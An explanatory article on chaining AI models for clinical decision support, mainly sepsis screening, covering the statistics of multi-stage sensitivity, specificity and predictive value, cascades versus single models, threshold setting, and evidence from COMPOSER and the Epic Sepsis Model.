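# Chaining AI models in clinical decision support: screening, assessment, validation and human review

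## What a tiered clinical pipeline is

A tiered clinical pipeline is a set of AI models that run in a fixed order on a patient's data. Each model uses the previous model's output or runs only on the patients that model selected. In the full design, a screening model that needs little computation scores everyone, a more detailed assessment model examines the patients flagged by screening, a validation model checks the assessment, and a clinician decides what to do. Hospitals use screening models widely, and at least one health system has added an assessment model after one, but the validation stage is still mostly a proposal.

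Much of the evidence concerns sepsis, a runaway response to infection that damages the patient's organs. Early treatment is very important, but the early signs resemble those of many other illnesses, so sepsis is a natural target for software that monitors every patient.

### Scores, recommendations and actions

Tiered clinical pipelines are a form of clinical decision support. *Clinical Decision Support*, from ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, defines the term to cover any digital tool that provides "timely and person-specific information" to improve care. This includes reminders, treatment guidelines, patient summaries and bundles of standard orders as well as AI. It matters a good deal whether the software produces a score, a recommendation or an action.

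A risk score, such as 0.64 for sepsis in the next four hours, does not specify what to do. In *From Algorithm to Bedside*, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) advise clinicians to ask first which decision a tool is meant to change. They warn that a risk prediction without a linked action usually becomes one more number in a crowded record.

A recommendation proposes something the clinician may accept or reject, such as considering blood cultures or a ranked list of likely diagnoses. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, separates software that offers a clinician options from software that issues a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". The distinction depends on more than wording. The FDA is lenient about a tool that estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure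 and a blood test, but keeps its oversight of the same tool if it predicts an event within 24 hours. According to its guidance on urgent decisions, a hurried clinician cannot check the basis of an output and so relies on it. Even a score can therefore work much like a directive when time is short.

When software takes an action, it changes something before anyone has agreed to it. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically called the hospital's rapid response team. The automatic calls were associated with more team activations and fewer inpatient deaths, though this association cannot show that the alert was the cause. Software can also prepare an action without taking it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, distinguishes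 drafting a set of orders for a clinician's approval from placing an order.

### One patient, stage by stage

Take an invented patient, a woman of 71 who arrives at an emergency department dizzy and slightly confused.

The screening model receives numbers: a heart rate of 112, a low blood pressure, a temperature of 37.9 °C, a raised white-cell count, her age and her existing conditions. It runs again every hour as new results come in. It gives her a score of 0.64. The hospital has set the threshold for flagging a patient at 0.50, so she goes on to the next stage. Staff don't see the score yet. A patient who scores 0.30 goes no further, and staff care for that patient as they would have without the software. Some screening models don't score every patient. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes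 a sepsis model that returns "indeterminate" when a patient's data look too unfamiliar to score.

The assessment model is a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that can read notes and write answers. It receives the flag, the triage note, the physician's unfinished note and the X-ray report. From these it extracts three days of burning on urination, low fluid intake, a new blood pressure tablet and a clear chest X-ray. It then writes a short paragraph that lists sepsis from a urinary infection as likely, dehydration together with the new tablet as the main alternative, and a positive blood culture. It supports each point with a sentence from the notes. No clinician has seen the flag or the paragraph yet.

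The validation model receives both that paragraph and the raw record, because without the record it could check the paragraph only for internal consistency. It compares each statement with its source and finds one that the record doesn't support, because staff have taken a blood culture but the laboratory has not reported a result. The model reports that it removed this claim and that the other findings still support the conclusion. A different design might hold back the alert, return the case to the assessment model or send it to a person with a warning. The hospital has to choose one of these responses in advance.

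The physician now sees the alert, the score, the corrected paragraph with its source sentences, and a note that the check removed a claim. The physician examines the woman, agrees that infection is likely, and orders antibiotics and fluids. Dismissing the alert would have been an equally proper use of the system. Hospitals differ in whom they alert first. At UC San Diego, for example, the sepsis screening model notifies nursing staff, who then review the case with the physician.

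### How to measure a stage

Suppose the woman is one of 1,000 emergency patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, and the screening model sorts them as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the tested population that has the condition, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

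Seven in ten alerts are wrong, even though the model raises no alert for nine in ten patients without sepsis, because those patients outnumber septic ones nineteen to one. The positive predictive value falls as prevalence falls. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would flag 8 of them along with 99 patients without sepsis, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 7%.

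The hospital controls the threshold. Lowering it might let the model flag 45 of the 50 septic patients, while raising the number of false alarms from 95 to 190. Sensitivity would rise to 90%, specificity would fall to 80%, and fewer than one alert in five would be correct. With a single model, changing the threshold reduces missed cases by adding false alarms, or the reverse, which is a large part of the case for adding a second model.

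### Why anyone chains models

The simplest reason to chain models is cost per patient. A screening model that uses a few dozen numbers costs almost nothing to run, so a hospital can run it every hour on everyone. Reading notes takes far more computing. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage sepsis system in which an LLM searches the notes for about fifty signs and symptoms, three times each. Because the LLM ran only on patients with uncertain scores, it averaged about ten calls a day, and the team could switch its hardware off between calls. This argument weakens as language models get cheaper. If a hospital could one day afford to run a single large model over every patient's whole record, chaining would need a justification other than cost.

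Clinicians' time does not get cheaper in the same way. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that clinical demand exceeds capacity, so hospitals must keep moving staff effort from one group of patients to another. If each alert in the example above takes ten minutes to investigate, 135 alerts take more than 22 hours of staff time, almost 16 of them spent on patients without sepsis. A second model that ruled out even half of the false alarms would save staff about a working day.

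False alarms also do harm beyond the time they take. Staff who have answered several in a shift give the next alert less attention, and some patients get antibiotics they did not need. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, and Abdelqader and colleagues cite an outside evaluation in which it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. A chain lets the hospital set the first model's threshold low, so that it misses few patients, and use the second model to filter out the extra false alarms. Shashikumar and colleagues did this, lowering their threshold from 0.6 to 0.5, and on past records the two-stage system produced about three-quarters fewer false alarms than the screening model alone. Their count favoured the system, though, because an alert on a patient without sepsis counted as false only if severe sepsis came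 first on the LLM's list of diagnoses, while the system could raise an alert when it came fifth.

The last reason for chaining models is that clinical data come in different forms and at different times. Vital signs and laboratory results are available as numbers, in a regular format, from the first hour. Notes come later and are often incomplete, but they contain information the numbers lack, such as the patient's history, the examination findings and the radiologist's reading of a scan. A compact model trained on numbers suits the measurements and a language model suits the notes, and in a chain each can run when its data are ready.

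Medicine used two-step testing long before AI. Laboratories screen blood for HIV with an inexpensive, very sensitive test and confirm positive results with a different one. A suspicious mammogram leads to more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. The second test can be slower, more expensive or more invasive because few people need it. Its positive results are also easier to trust because the disease is more common among people the first test flagged. In the example, prevalence is 30% among the 135 flagged patients, up from 5% before screening. The analogy with chained AI models is imperfect, because a biopsy examines tissue that the mammogram only pictured, while a second model may read much the same record as the first, written by the same staff and with the same gaps.

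### Where the person stands

In the invented case, a physician approved everything before it took effect. This is one of three arrangements for which Poursoltan and colleagues give working definitions.

With a human in the loop, a staff member reviews the output and decides whether and how to use it. With a human on the loop, the software starts an action first, and staff then check flagged or sampled cases while there is still time to correct a mistake. In an automated arrangement, the software completes the task alone and passes on only cases that meet preset criteria. For the 71-year-old woman, antibiotics wait for the physician under the first arrangement. Under the second, the pipeline might immediately order a repeat blood test, which a nurse could cancel. Under the third, it might reschedule her next set of vital signs without anyone looking at her case.

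The automatic call to the rapid response team best fits the second arrangement, since the call goes out without review and clinicians then judge the patient at the bedside. Poursoltan and colleagues describe a Utah programme that lets AI models refill prescriptions as a sign of demand for automation. But they do not treat automation as the goal, and they think case-by-case approval may permanently remain right for many uses. They also describe silent deployment, in which a model runs on live patients and logs its output but shows it to no one. Hospitals use it to test a model before it affects care.

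One pipeline can contain more than one of these arrangements. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides the range into five levels of autonomy and, for this reason, assigns a level to each task and action separately. In the example, the physician approves every alert, but the pipeline is automated for the 865 patients the model did not flag, ten of whom have sepsis, because no one reviews their results.

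### What hospitals run and what is still a proposal

Screening models are in routine use, and some have supporting evidence from trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, includes a randomised trial in a Thai hospital in which a real-time sepsis alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.

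Two-stage systems have also been used in patient care. The sepsis system with an LLM as its second stage ran silently in two UC San Diego emergency departments in spring 2024. According to *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, it then went live and produced 1,978 alerts between August 2024 and March 2025. It follows the design above, except that a score over 0.75 triggers an alert immediately and the LLM handles only the uncertain scores below that.

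The full chain of three models is a proposal. The closest thing to a working validation stage comes from stroke research, where *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning* tested layered checks on data that a language model had extracted from emergency records: fixed rules, a comparison with the source text, a flag for odd-looking records, then human review. This was a validation study, and its figure for how many cases clinicians would have to review in live use is a forecast. For heart failure, *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a modular system whose autonomy varies with risk.

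Hospitals use language models to check the work of their staff. HospiMedica reports on an LLM developed with UC San Diego Health that reviews charts to see whether sepsis care met a national quality measure, a task that takes human abstractors 63 steps. Emergency department leaders validate its findings before the treating teams see them. This system audits care already given, whereas a validation model in a pipeline would have to catch another model's mistake before anyone acted on it.

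## How the accuracy of several stages combines

A pipeline has its own sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, separate from those of each model in it. These values depend on how good each model is, on the rule that combines the models' flags, and on how often the models are wrong about the same patients. A model that either flags a patient or doesn't can be treated as a diagnostic test here, so the formulas statisticians use for sequences of laboratory tests also apply to sequences of these models.

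### When every stage must flag the patient

In the simplest tiered pipeline, a patient reaches the clinician only if every model flags them. Let Se1 and Se2 be the sensitivities of two stages, and FPR1 and FPR2 their false-positive rates. A stage's false-positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom it flags, which is one minus its specificity. Then:

Joint sensitivity = Se1 × Se2

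Joint false-positive rate = FPR1 × FPR2

Both formulas hold only if the stages' errors are independent given the true diagnosis. Among patients who have the condition, a flag from one stage must make a flag from the other neither more nor less likely, and the same must hold among patients who don't have it. With more stages, the products simply get longer, as Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) show in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*. The positive predictive value then follows from the joint figures and the prevalence f:

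Positive predictive value = f × Se ÷ (f × Se + (1 − f) × FPR)

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients, of whom 200 have the condition. Sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 and 0.80 for the screening model, 0.85 and 0.90 for the assessment model, and 0.95 and 0.50 for the validation model. Of the cases that reach it, the validation model therefore keeps nearly all the true ones and removes half of the false alarms.

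| | With the condition | Without it | Total still flagged | Positive predictive value | True cases lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 2% | |
| After stage 1 (screening) | 180 | 1,960 | 2,140 | 8% | 20 |
| After stage 2 (assessment) | 153 | 196 | 349 | 44% | 27 |
| After stage 3 (validation) | 145 | 98 | 243 | 60% | 8 |

The clinician gets 243 alerts instead of 2,140, and most of the 243 are correct. However, the pipeline's overall sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.73, so it misses about 55 of the 200 patients, even though each stage finds at least 85% of the true cases it receives.

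Stage 1 clears 392 patients without the condition for each true case it misses, stage 2 clears 65, and stage 3, the validation model, clears 13. A validation model with that ratio is worth including only if a false alarm does more than a thirteenth of the harm of a missed case. That seems unlikely for sepsis, but it might be true for a slowly progressing condition with a risky follow-up test.

If the stages' errors are independent, the order of the stages does not affect these final figures, but it does affect how often each model runs. With the screening model first, the assessment model runs 2,140 times instead of 10,000.

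### When one flag is enough

A hospital could instead alert the clinician when either of two models flags the patient. A patient with the condition then slips through only if both models miss them:

Joint sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se1) × (1 − Se2)

Joint false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − FPR1) × (1 − FPR2)

With the first two models of the example, this rule finds 197 of the 200 patients instead of 153. It also raises 2,744 false alarms instead of 196, and only about 7% of alerts are correct.

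Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated both rules for COVID-19 on 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected, using the same rapid antigen test and slower laboratory PCR test each time. When only people with a positive rapid test went on to PCR, the two tests together found 12,600 infections and gave 48 false positives. When only people with a negative rapid test went on to PCR, the tests found 19,400 infections and gave 3,952 false positives.

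Real pipelines can mix the rules. In the UC San Diego sepsis system, for example, scores above an upper threshold bypass the language model. Suppose that in the running example 80 of the 180 true cases flagged by stage 1 scored above the upper threshold, along with 200 of the 1,960 false positives, and that stage 2 worked equally well on the rest. The two stages would then pass on 165 true cases instead of 153, and 376 false alarms instead of 196. The bypass would recover some of the sensitivity lost at stage 2, but lower the positive predictive value from 44% to 30%.

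### Why no later stage recovers a patient the first removed

When every stage must flag the patient, the pipeline cannot be more sensitive than its least sensitive stage. If a weak first test misses a patient, the second test is never used, however good it is (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*). Even if stages 2 and 3 of the example were perfect, the pipeline would still miss 20 patients. In the COVID-19 simulation, the strategy of confirming positives missed 7,400 infected people, 6,000 of whom never had a PCR test.

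*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of reliability in systems built from several language models, notes that duplicating the final model cannot correct an error that every copy receives from the same earlier stage.

A patient the screening model misses can be caught only outside that run of the chain. A clinician may notice the patient, staff may audit a sample of those screened out, or the model may run again an hour later on new measurements. The repeat run can catch some missed patients, but fewer than one might expect, because a patient with an unusual presentation will probably still have it an hour later.

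### When the stages are wrong about the same patients

Independence is a strong assumption for two models that examine the same person. The standard correction adds a covariance, a number for how much more often the two stages agree than chance would give. It takes two of them, covS among patients with the condition and covF among patients without it. Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017) write the formulas out in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel infection in sheep:

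| Rule | Joint sensitivity | Joint false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | Se1 × Se2 + covS | FPR1 × FPR2 + covF |
| Either may flag | 1 − (1 − Se1) × (1 − Se2) − covS | 1 − (1 − FPR1) × (1 − FPR2) − covF |

If the stages' errors were independent, stage 2 would pass 10% of the 1,960 false positives from stage 1. But stage 1 has already misclassified these patients, perhaps because they have a fast heart rate and a fever for some other reason, and stage 2 may well misclassify them too. If stage 2 passes 30% of them, it sends on 588 false positives instead of 196. If stage 3 still halves that number, 294 reach the clinician along with the same 145 true cases, and the final positive predictive value falls from 60% to about 33%.

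This may not show up in stage 2's own test results. Its specificity over all 9,800 patients without the condition can still be exactly 90%, even if its mistakes are concentrated among the people stage 1 also got wrong. The covariance here is 0.04, half the largest value possible for these two specificities. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses that halfway point to represent moderate dependence, so the example isn't extreme.

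Among patients who have the condition, positive dependence between the stages raises joint sensitivity when both must flag a patient and lowers it when either flag is enough. When both must flag, stage 2 can miss patients that stage 1 found, but this seldom happens if the two models detect the same patients. At the limit, all 170 patients whom stage 2 can detect are among the 180 that stage 1 flagged, and the joint sensitivity is 0.85 instead of the 0.77 expected if the stages were independent. When either flag is enough, the second model helps only by finding patients the first one missed. If it misses all of them too, the joint sensitivity is 0.90 instead of 0.985.

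Fanshawe and colleagues show the second effect with real patients. In their data, 1,309 people with symptoms took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught nine of the ten cancers. If the errors were independent, counting a positive result on either test should have raised the sensitivity from 0.900 to 0.990. It stayed at 0.900 because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. With so few cancers, the confidence interval is wide, from 0.60 to 0.98, but the lack of improvement is what one would expect from repeating the same test.

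The dependence between two tests can also differ between sick and healthy people. Böttcher and colleagues compared nine rapid antibody tests for COVID-19 in pairs. Among people who had been infected, both tests in a pair were positive 1.42 times as often, on average, as independence predicts. Among uninfected people, both were negative almost exactly as often as predicted. A hospital therefore has to estimate the covariance separately for each group.

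*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* accepts the assumption of independence only for tests that rest on different biology, such as visible tissue damage and a genetic test. Even those tests may not be fully independent. In the sheep study, the model that best fitted the data needed some dependence between the blood tests, which detect antibodies, and the stool test, which detects bacterial DNA. Independence is harder to justify for two AI models that work from the same record. In one dermatology experiment, *Coupled or Independent?* (2026), two components given the same image were both wrong and agreed with each other in 71% of faulty cases.

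A hospital that doesn't know the covariances can still calculate limits, using bounds from Böttcher and colleagues that assume nothing about dependence. For the three stages of the example, the joint sensitivity must lie between 0.70 and 0.85, so the pipeline misses between 30 and 60 of the 200 patients. The number of false alarms could be anywhere from 0 to 980, which puts the final positive predictive value between 12.5% and 100%. Testing the three models separately therefore gives a usefully narrow range for the number of missed patients, but almost no information about how many alerts will be right.

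The same worst-case reasoning can be used to set an error limit for each stage. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) divides the total error allowance by the number of models in the chain, because their errors may add up. To be sure of missing no more than 10% of true cases, a designer of a three-stage chain would let each stage miss about 3%. It is better still to measure each stage on the patients who actually reach it. Multiplying the stages' rates then gives an exact result even if their errors are related, because the rates measured at stage 2 already reflect that dependence.

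Extra checking stages can also improve reliability only up to a limit. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) proves that if some share of wrong outputs would pass every checker of a given family, that share sets the limit, however many such checkers are added. Suppose 5% of stage 1's false positives, or 98 patients, would pass any model that works from the record. The positive predictive value then cannot exceed about 65%, even if the later stages lose no true cases.

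### Why multiplying accuracies misleads

Multiplying the accuracy of each stage is a common but poor way to estimate a pipeline's reliability. For three models that are 90%, 85% and 97% accurate, this gives 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.97, or about 74%. The calculation resembles the one for joint sensitivity.

Accuracy, the share of all patients a model classifies correctly, does not show which kind of error the model makes. In the running example, a model that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate, while the screening model, which finds nine in ten true cases, is 80% accurate.

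A second problem is that the product gives the chance that every stage is right, but the pipeline can reach the right answer even when one stage is wrong. Stage 2 exists to correct stage 1's false alarms, and in the example it corrects 1,764 of them. Over all 10,000 patients, the three stages have accuracies of about 80%, 90% and 51%, which multiply to 37%, but the pipeline as a whole classifies 98.5% of patients correctly. Neither number is much use to a hospital, because even the higher one doesn't show that the pipeline missed 55 patients.

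Multiplying the accuracies of the stages can also overestimate the accuracy of the chain. Developers usually measure each model on clean inputs, but later models in a chain receive whatever the earlier ones produced. In *Planner-as-Router* (2026), which studied chains of language models, multiplying the accuracies of the separate steps predicted success on 77.5% of tasks, but the measured rate was 25.0%. This was a small pilot with an acknowledged confound, so the size of the gap is unreliable. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) used 18,000 tasks to test whether models fail independently, and found that two copies of one model failed together on 90.0% of the tasks where either failed. A calculation that treats the second copy as an independent safeguard therefore greatly overestimates the protection it adds.

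Multiplying success rates suits a series of steps when every step must succeed and none can correct another's failure. *GraphFlow* (2026) reports that, in a pilot of automated clinical workflows, software successfully created orders in the health record on 97.08% of attempts. If failures were independent, ten such steps would all succeed about 74% of the time. Shared outages and automatic retries make the actual rate higher or lower.

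### One strong model against a cascade

In computer science, a cascade is a slightly different kind of chain. A small model tries every question first and passes those it is unsure about to a bigger model, whose answer is final. No patients drop out, as unflagged patients do in a screening pipeline. The comparison is still relevant here because it tests the assumption that running a small model first is sensible.

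Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, prove a formula for the error rate of a two-model cascade:

Cascade error = (1 − d) × e_small + d × e_big + Cov(deferral, big model's errors) − Cov(deferral, small model's errors)

Here d is the share of cases the small model defers, and e_small and e_big are the two models' error rates over all cases. The first two terms give the error rate of a cascade that defers at random. The last term lowers that rate when the small model defers the cases it would have got wrong. The remaining covariance raises it when the deferred cases are also hard for the big model. The formula follows because the cascade errs when the small model keeps a case and gets it wrong, or defers a case and the big model gets it wrong. Each of these events can be written as a product of two 0/1 variables, and the average of a product is the product of the averages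 plus a covariance.

As an example, suppose the small model is wrong on 20% of cases, the big model is wrong on 8%, and the small model defers 30%. Random deferral would give an error rate of 16.4%. If instead the small model would have been wrong on half of the cases it defers, and the big model is wrong on 16% of them, the covariance between deferral and error is 0.09 for the small model and 0.024 for the big one. The cascade's error rate is then 16.4 + 2.4 − 9 = 9.8%. This is close to the big model's 8%, though the big model runs on only 30% of cases.

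Whether the remaining 1.8 points matter depends on what an error costs. If the small model costs half a cent per case and the big one five cents, the cascade saves three cents per case. Dividing that by 0.018 gives a break-even cost of about $1.70 per error. If an error costs more than that, using the big model alone is cheaper overall.

Zellinger and Thomson ran this comparison on the hardest questions of a school mathematics benchmark, with Qwen3 235B as the big model. If waiting time costs nothing, the big model alone generally beat the cascades once an error cost more than $0.10. That threshold rose to $10 when waiting cost $0.50 per minute, and to $1,000 at $10 per minute. They estimated that an error in medical diagnosis costs about $333, reasoning that roughly one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a malpractice payout averaging $500,000. They conclude that a hospital automating diagnosis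 may do better to avoid cascades.

The conclusion assumes that waiting is cheap, since the crossover is above $333 at the paper's highest price for time. It also assumes that all errors are equally costly, although a missed sepsis and a false alarm have very different consequences. The questions each have a single correct answer, which many diagnoses don't. The June 2025 prices were also unusual, because the big model was the cheapest of the six per unit of text and GPT-4.1, one of the supposedly small models, cost nine times as much. Reasoning models such as Qwen3 still tend to cost more per question because they write much more, but a cascade offers little benefit when its first stage isn't cheap.

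An exception in their results was the cascade with Llama 3.1 405B as the small model, which beat the big model alone at error prices up to $10,000 in most scenarios. Llama 405B was less accurate at math than the smaller Llama model, but it was better at detecting its own errors, so its last covariance was larger. It also graded all the models' answers, which may have slightly inflated its results. A first stage's ability to identify which cases to pass on therefore matters more than its accuracy.

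Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, reports a more favorable result for cascades under a fixed budget. Two-model cascades beat the best single model the budget could buy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points across five benchmarks. Allowing three or more models added at most 0.43 points, and usually nothing. In simulations, a third model helped only when the confidence score reflected the current model's own mistakes. When the score also reflected difficulty that all the models shared, the cascade passed on cases that the later models also got wrong, and the gain disappeared. These results apply when the computing budget is the constraint, which is rare in a hospital, where an error costs hundreds of dollars and an answer costs a few cents.

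Evidence on prices since June 2025 is more about the gap between small and large models than about price lists, and the gap remains wide. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), cascades for marking students' work cost 49% to 81% less than always using the large model, though quality fell for the model family whose small member was poorly calibrated. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), another grading study, cascades matched the best single judge on seven of nine test sets for between 5.6% and 46.8% of its cost. But these percentages alone don't determine whether a cascade is worthwhile, because the break-even price is the saving in dollars divided by the difference in error rates. If both models became ten times cheaper, the break-even price would also fall tenfold, which would strengthen the case for the single strong model.

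In a screening pipeline, staff time costs more than computing. If the hospital in the running example dropped stage 1 and ran stage 2 on all 10,000 patients, it would find 170 true cases instead of 153 and raise 980 false alarms instead of 196. At eight cents per record, a plausible figure at June 2025 prices, the extra computing would cost about $630. At ten minutes of staff time per alert and $1 a minute, the extra false alarms would cost $7,840. Each of the 17 additional patients would therefore cost about $500 to find, over nine-tenths of it in staff time. That is more than Zellinger and Thomson's $333, but their figure includes the cost of the lawsuit and not the harm to the patient, and few people would let a septic patient go untreated to save $500. The stronger objection to dropping stage 1 is that 784 extra false alarms would strain staff attention.

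## The screening model and the patients it filters out

No later stage can recover a patient the screening model doesn't flag, so the model's threshold matters more than any other setting in the pipeline.

### Choosing the threshold

Hospitals usually set the threshold from past records. They pick a target, such as finding 80% of septic patients, and look up the score that would have met it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the revised Epic Sepsis Model silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals and tried three targets: finding at least 80% of septic patients, making at least 15% of alerts correct, and balancing sensitivity against specificity. The balanced threshold was 9 on a scale of 0 to 100. It found 82% of septic patients and flagged 19% of everyone else, so staff would have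 had to assess about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

A score of 9 on this scale does not mean a 9% risk, and the same score can mean different things in different hospitals. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) identified the threshold score that found 60% of septic patients at each of four US health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have found fewer than 60% of its septic patients.

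A target of 80% also needs a reason, and the reason depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Let M be the harm of a missed case and F the harm of a false alarm. Flagging a patient whose probability of having the condition is p prevents an expected harm of p × M and causes an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. Flagging is therefore worthwhile when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed case does 19 times the harm of a false alarm, the hospital should alert on any patient whose risk is above 5%. This rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the patients it gives a 5% risk turn out to have the condition.

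### What the middle band is for

The 5% rule suits a model whose flags go straight to a clinician, but adding an assessment model changes the calculation. The assessment model in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. If its errors are independent of the screening model's, a positive result multiplies the patient's odds of having the condition (the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it) by 0.85 ÷ 0.10, or 8.5. A negative result divides them by 0.90 ÷ 0.15, or 6.

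The assessment can change the decision only for patients in the middle band, whose risk lies between about 0.6% and 24%. For a patient with a 0.3% risk, even a positive assessment raises the risk only to about 2.5%, which is too low for an alert. For a patient with a 40% risk, even a negative assessment lowers it only to 10%, which is still high enough for one. The assessment model therefore examines only patients in the middle band. Patients below the band go no further, and patients above it trigger an alert at once.

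In this calculation, a second stage can lower the first threshold from 5% to about 0.6%. The UC San Diego sepsis system sends patients with scores from 0.5 to 0.75 to the LLM. A hospital might still run the assessment on patients above that range, because a physician may want a summary of the notes, but the alert shouldn't wait for it.

### When the model returns no score

Both thresholds are useful only if the score is meaningful for the patient. A model can produce a confident score for someone quite unlike the patients in its training data, or with half the usual measurements missing. COMPOSER, the screening model in the UC San Diego system, checks for such cases and returns the "indeterminate" results mentioned earlier.

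Shashikumar and colleagues' model works in three steps. A neural network first condenses the patient's measurements, and when staff took them, into a shorter list of numbers that depends little on missing tests or on one hospital's habits. A conformal check then compares that list with two stored collections, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. It measures how unusual the new case is and counts how many stored cases are at least as unusual. If the case fits neither collection, the model returns "indeterminate". Otherwise, it calculates a risk score.

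COMPOSER was developed and tested on 515,720 patients in the intensive care units and emergency departments of two US health systems. Across more than six million scoring attempts, the check rejected about 20% of those on patients without sepsis but only 8% of those on patients with it. The check is useful because it removes many potential false alarms and few true cases. In the typical patient group, it rejected every attempt for only about 1% of septic patients.

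With sensitivity fixed at 80%, COMPOSER raised 85% fewer false alarms per patient-hour in the second health system's intensive care units than an ordinary neural network given the same inputs. The positive predictive value rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. It should have risen much more if both models found the same cases, so the two measures probably count alarms differently. About half of the remaining false alarms were less wasteful than the term suggests, because they concerned patients who, within three days, had a suspected infection without organ damage, needed a ventilator, or met another of six criteria for serious illness.

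Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what staff should do with an indeterminate result. They suggest sorting these results by how much data is missing, so that some prompt extra laboratory tests, and treating a rising rate of them as a sign that the model needs retuning. The question matters more in a pipeline. If the software treats "indeterminate" as "not flagged", staff cannot tell a patient the model rated low-risk from one it could not rate, and the pipeline filters out the second patient without evidence that they are low-risk. Sending these cases to the assessment model would avoid that, but a fifth of attempts end this way, so the assessment model would run far more often.

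### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

UC San Diego began showing COMPOSER's alerts to emergency nurses in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar et al., 2024) compared the next 145 days with the 705 days before, covering 6,217 adults with sepsis. After the launch, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital. A statistical model fitted to the earlier period predicted 11.4%, a difference the team equates to 22 additional survivors. Staff completed the sepsis bundle, a standard set of early tests and treatments, for 53.4% of patients, against a predicted 48.4%. The system raised 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse, and nurses chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" for more than half of them.

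The mortality result depends heavily on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so the raw fall was 0.8 percentage points, and the rest of the reduction comes from that prediction. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and Boussina and colleagues did not run a randomised trial. Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to call a doctor, which would explain a benefit, though nurses presumably made that promise for the patients who looked most clearly infected. The study also left out the alerts' effects on patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

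### The Epic Sepsis Model, then and now

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is an example of a weak screening stage. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Its area under the curve was 0.63. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model missed two-thirds of the septic patients and raised alerts on 18% of hospitalisations, and only about 12% of those alerts were correct.

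Epic, the developer, had reported much better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how sepsis was defined, because Epic had identified it from billing codes. Another likely cause, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, is that the model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. In the 2021 study, the model identified only 183 septic patients whom staff had not given antibiotics in time, 7% of all those with sepsis.

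These figures are for the first version of Epic's model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at the four health systems and found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At thresholds that detected 60% of septic patients, between 13% and 26% of the new version's alerts were correct. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

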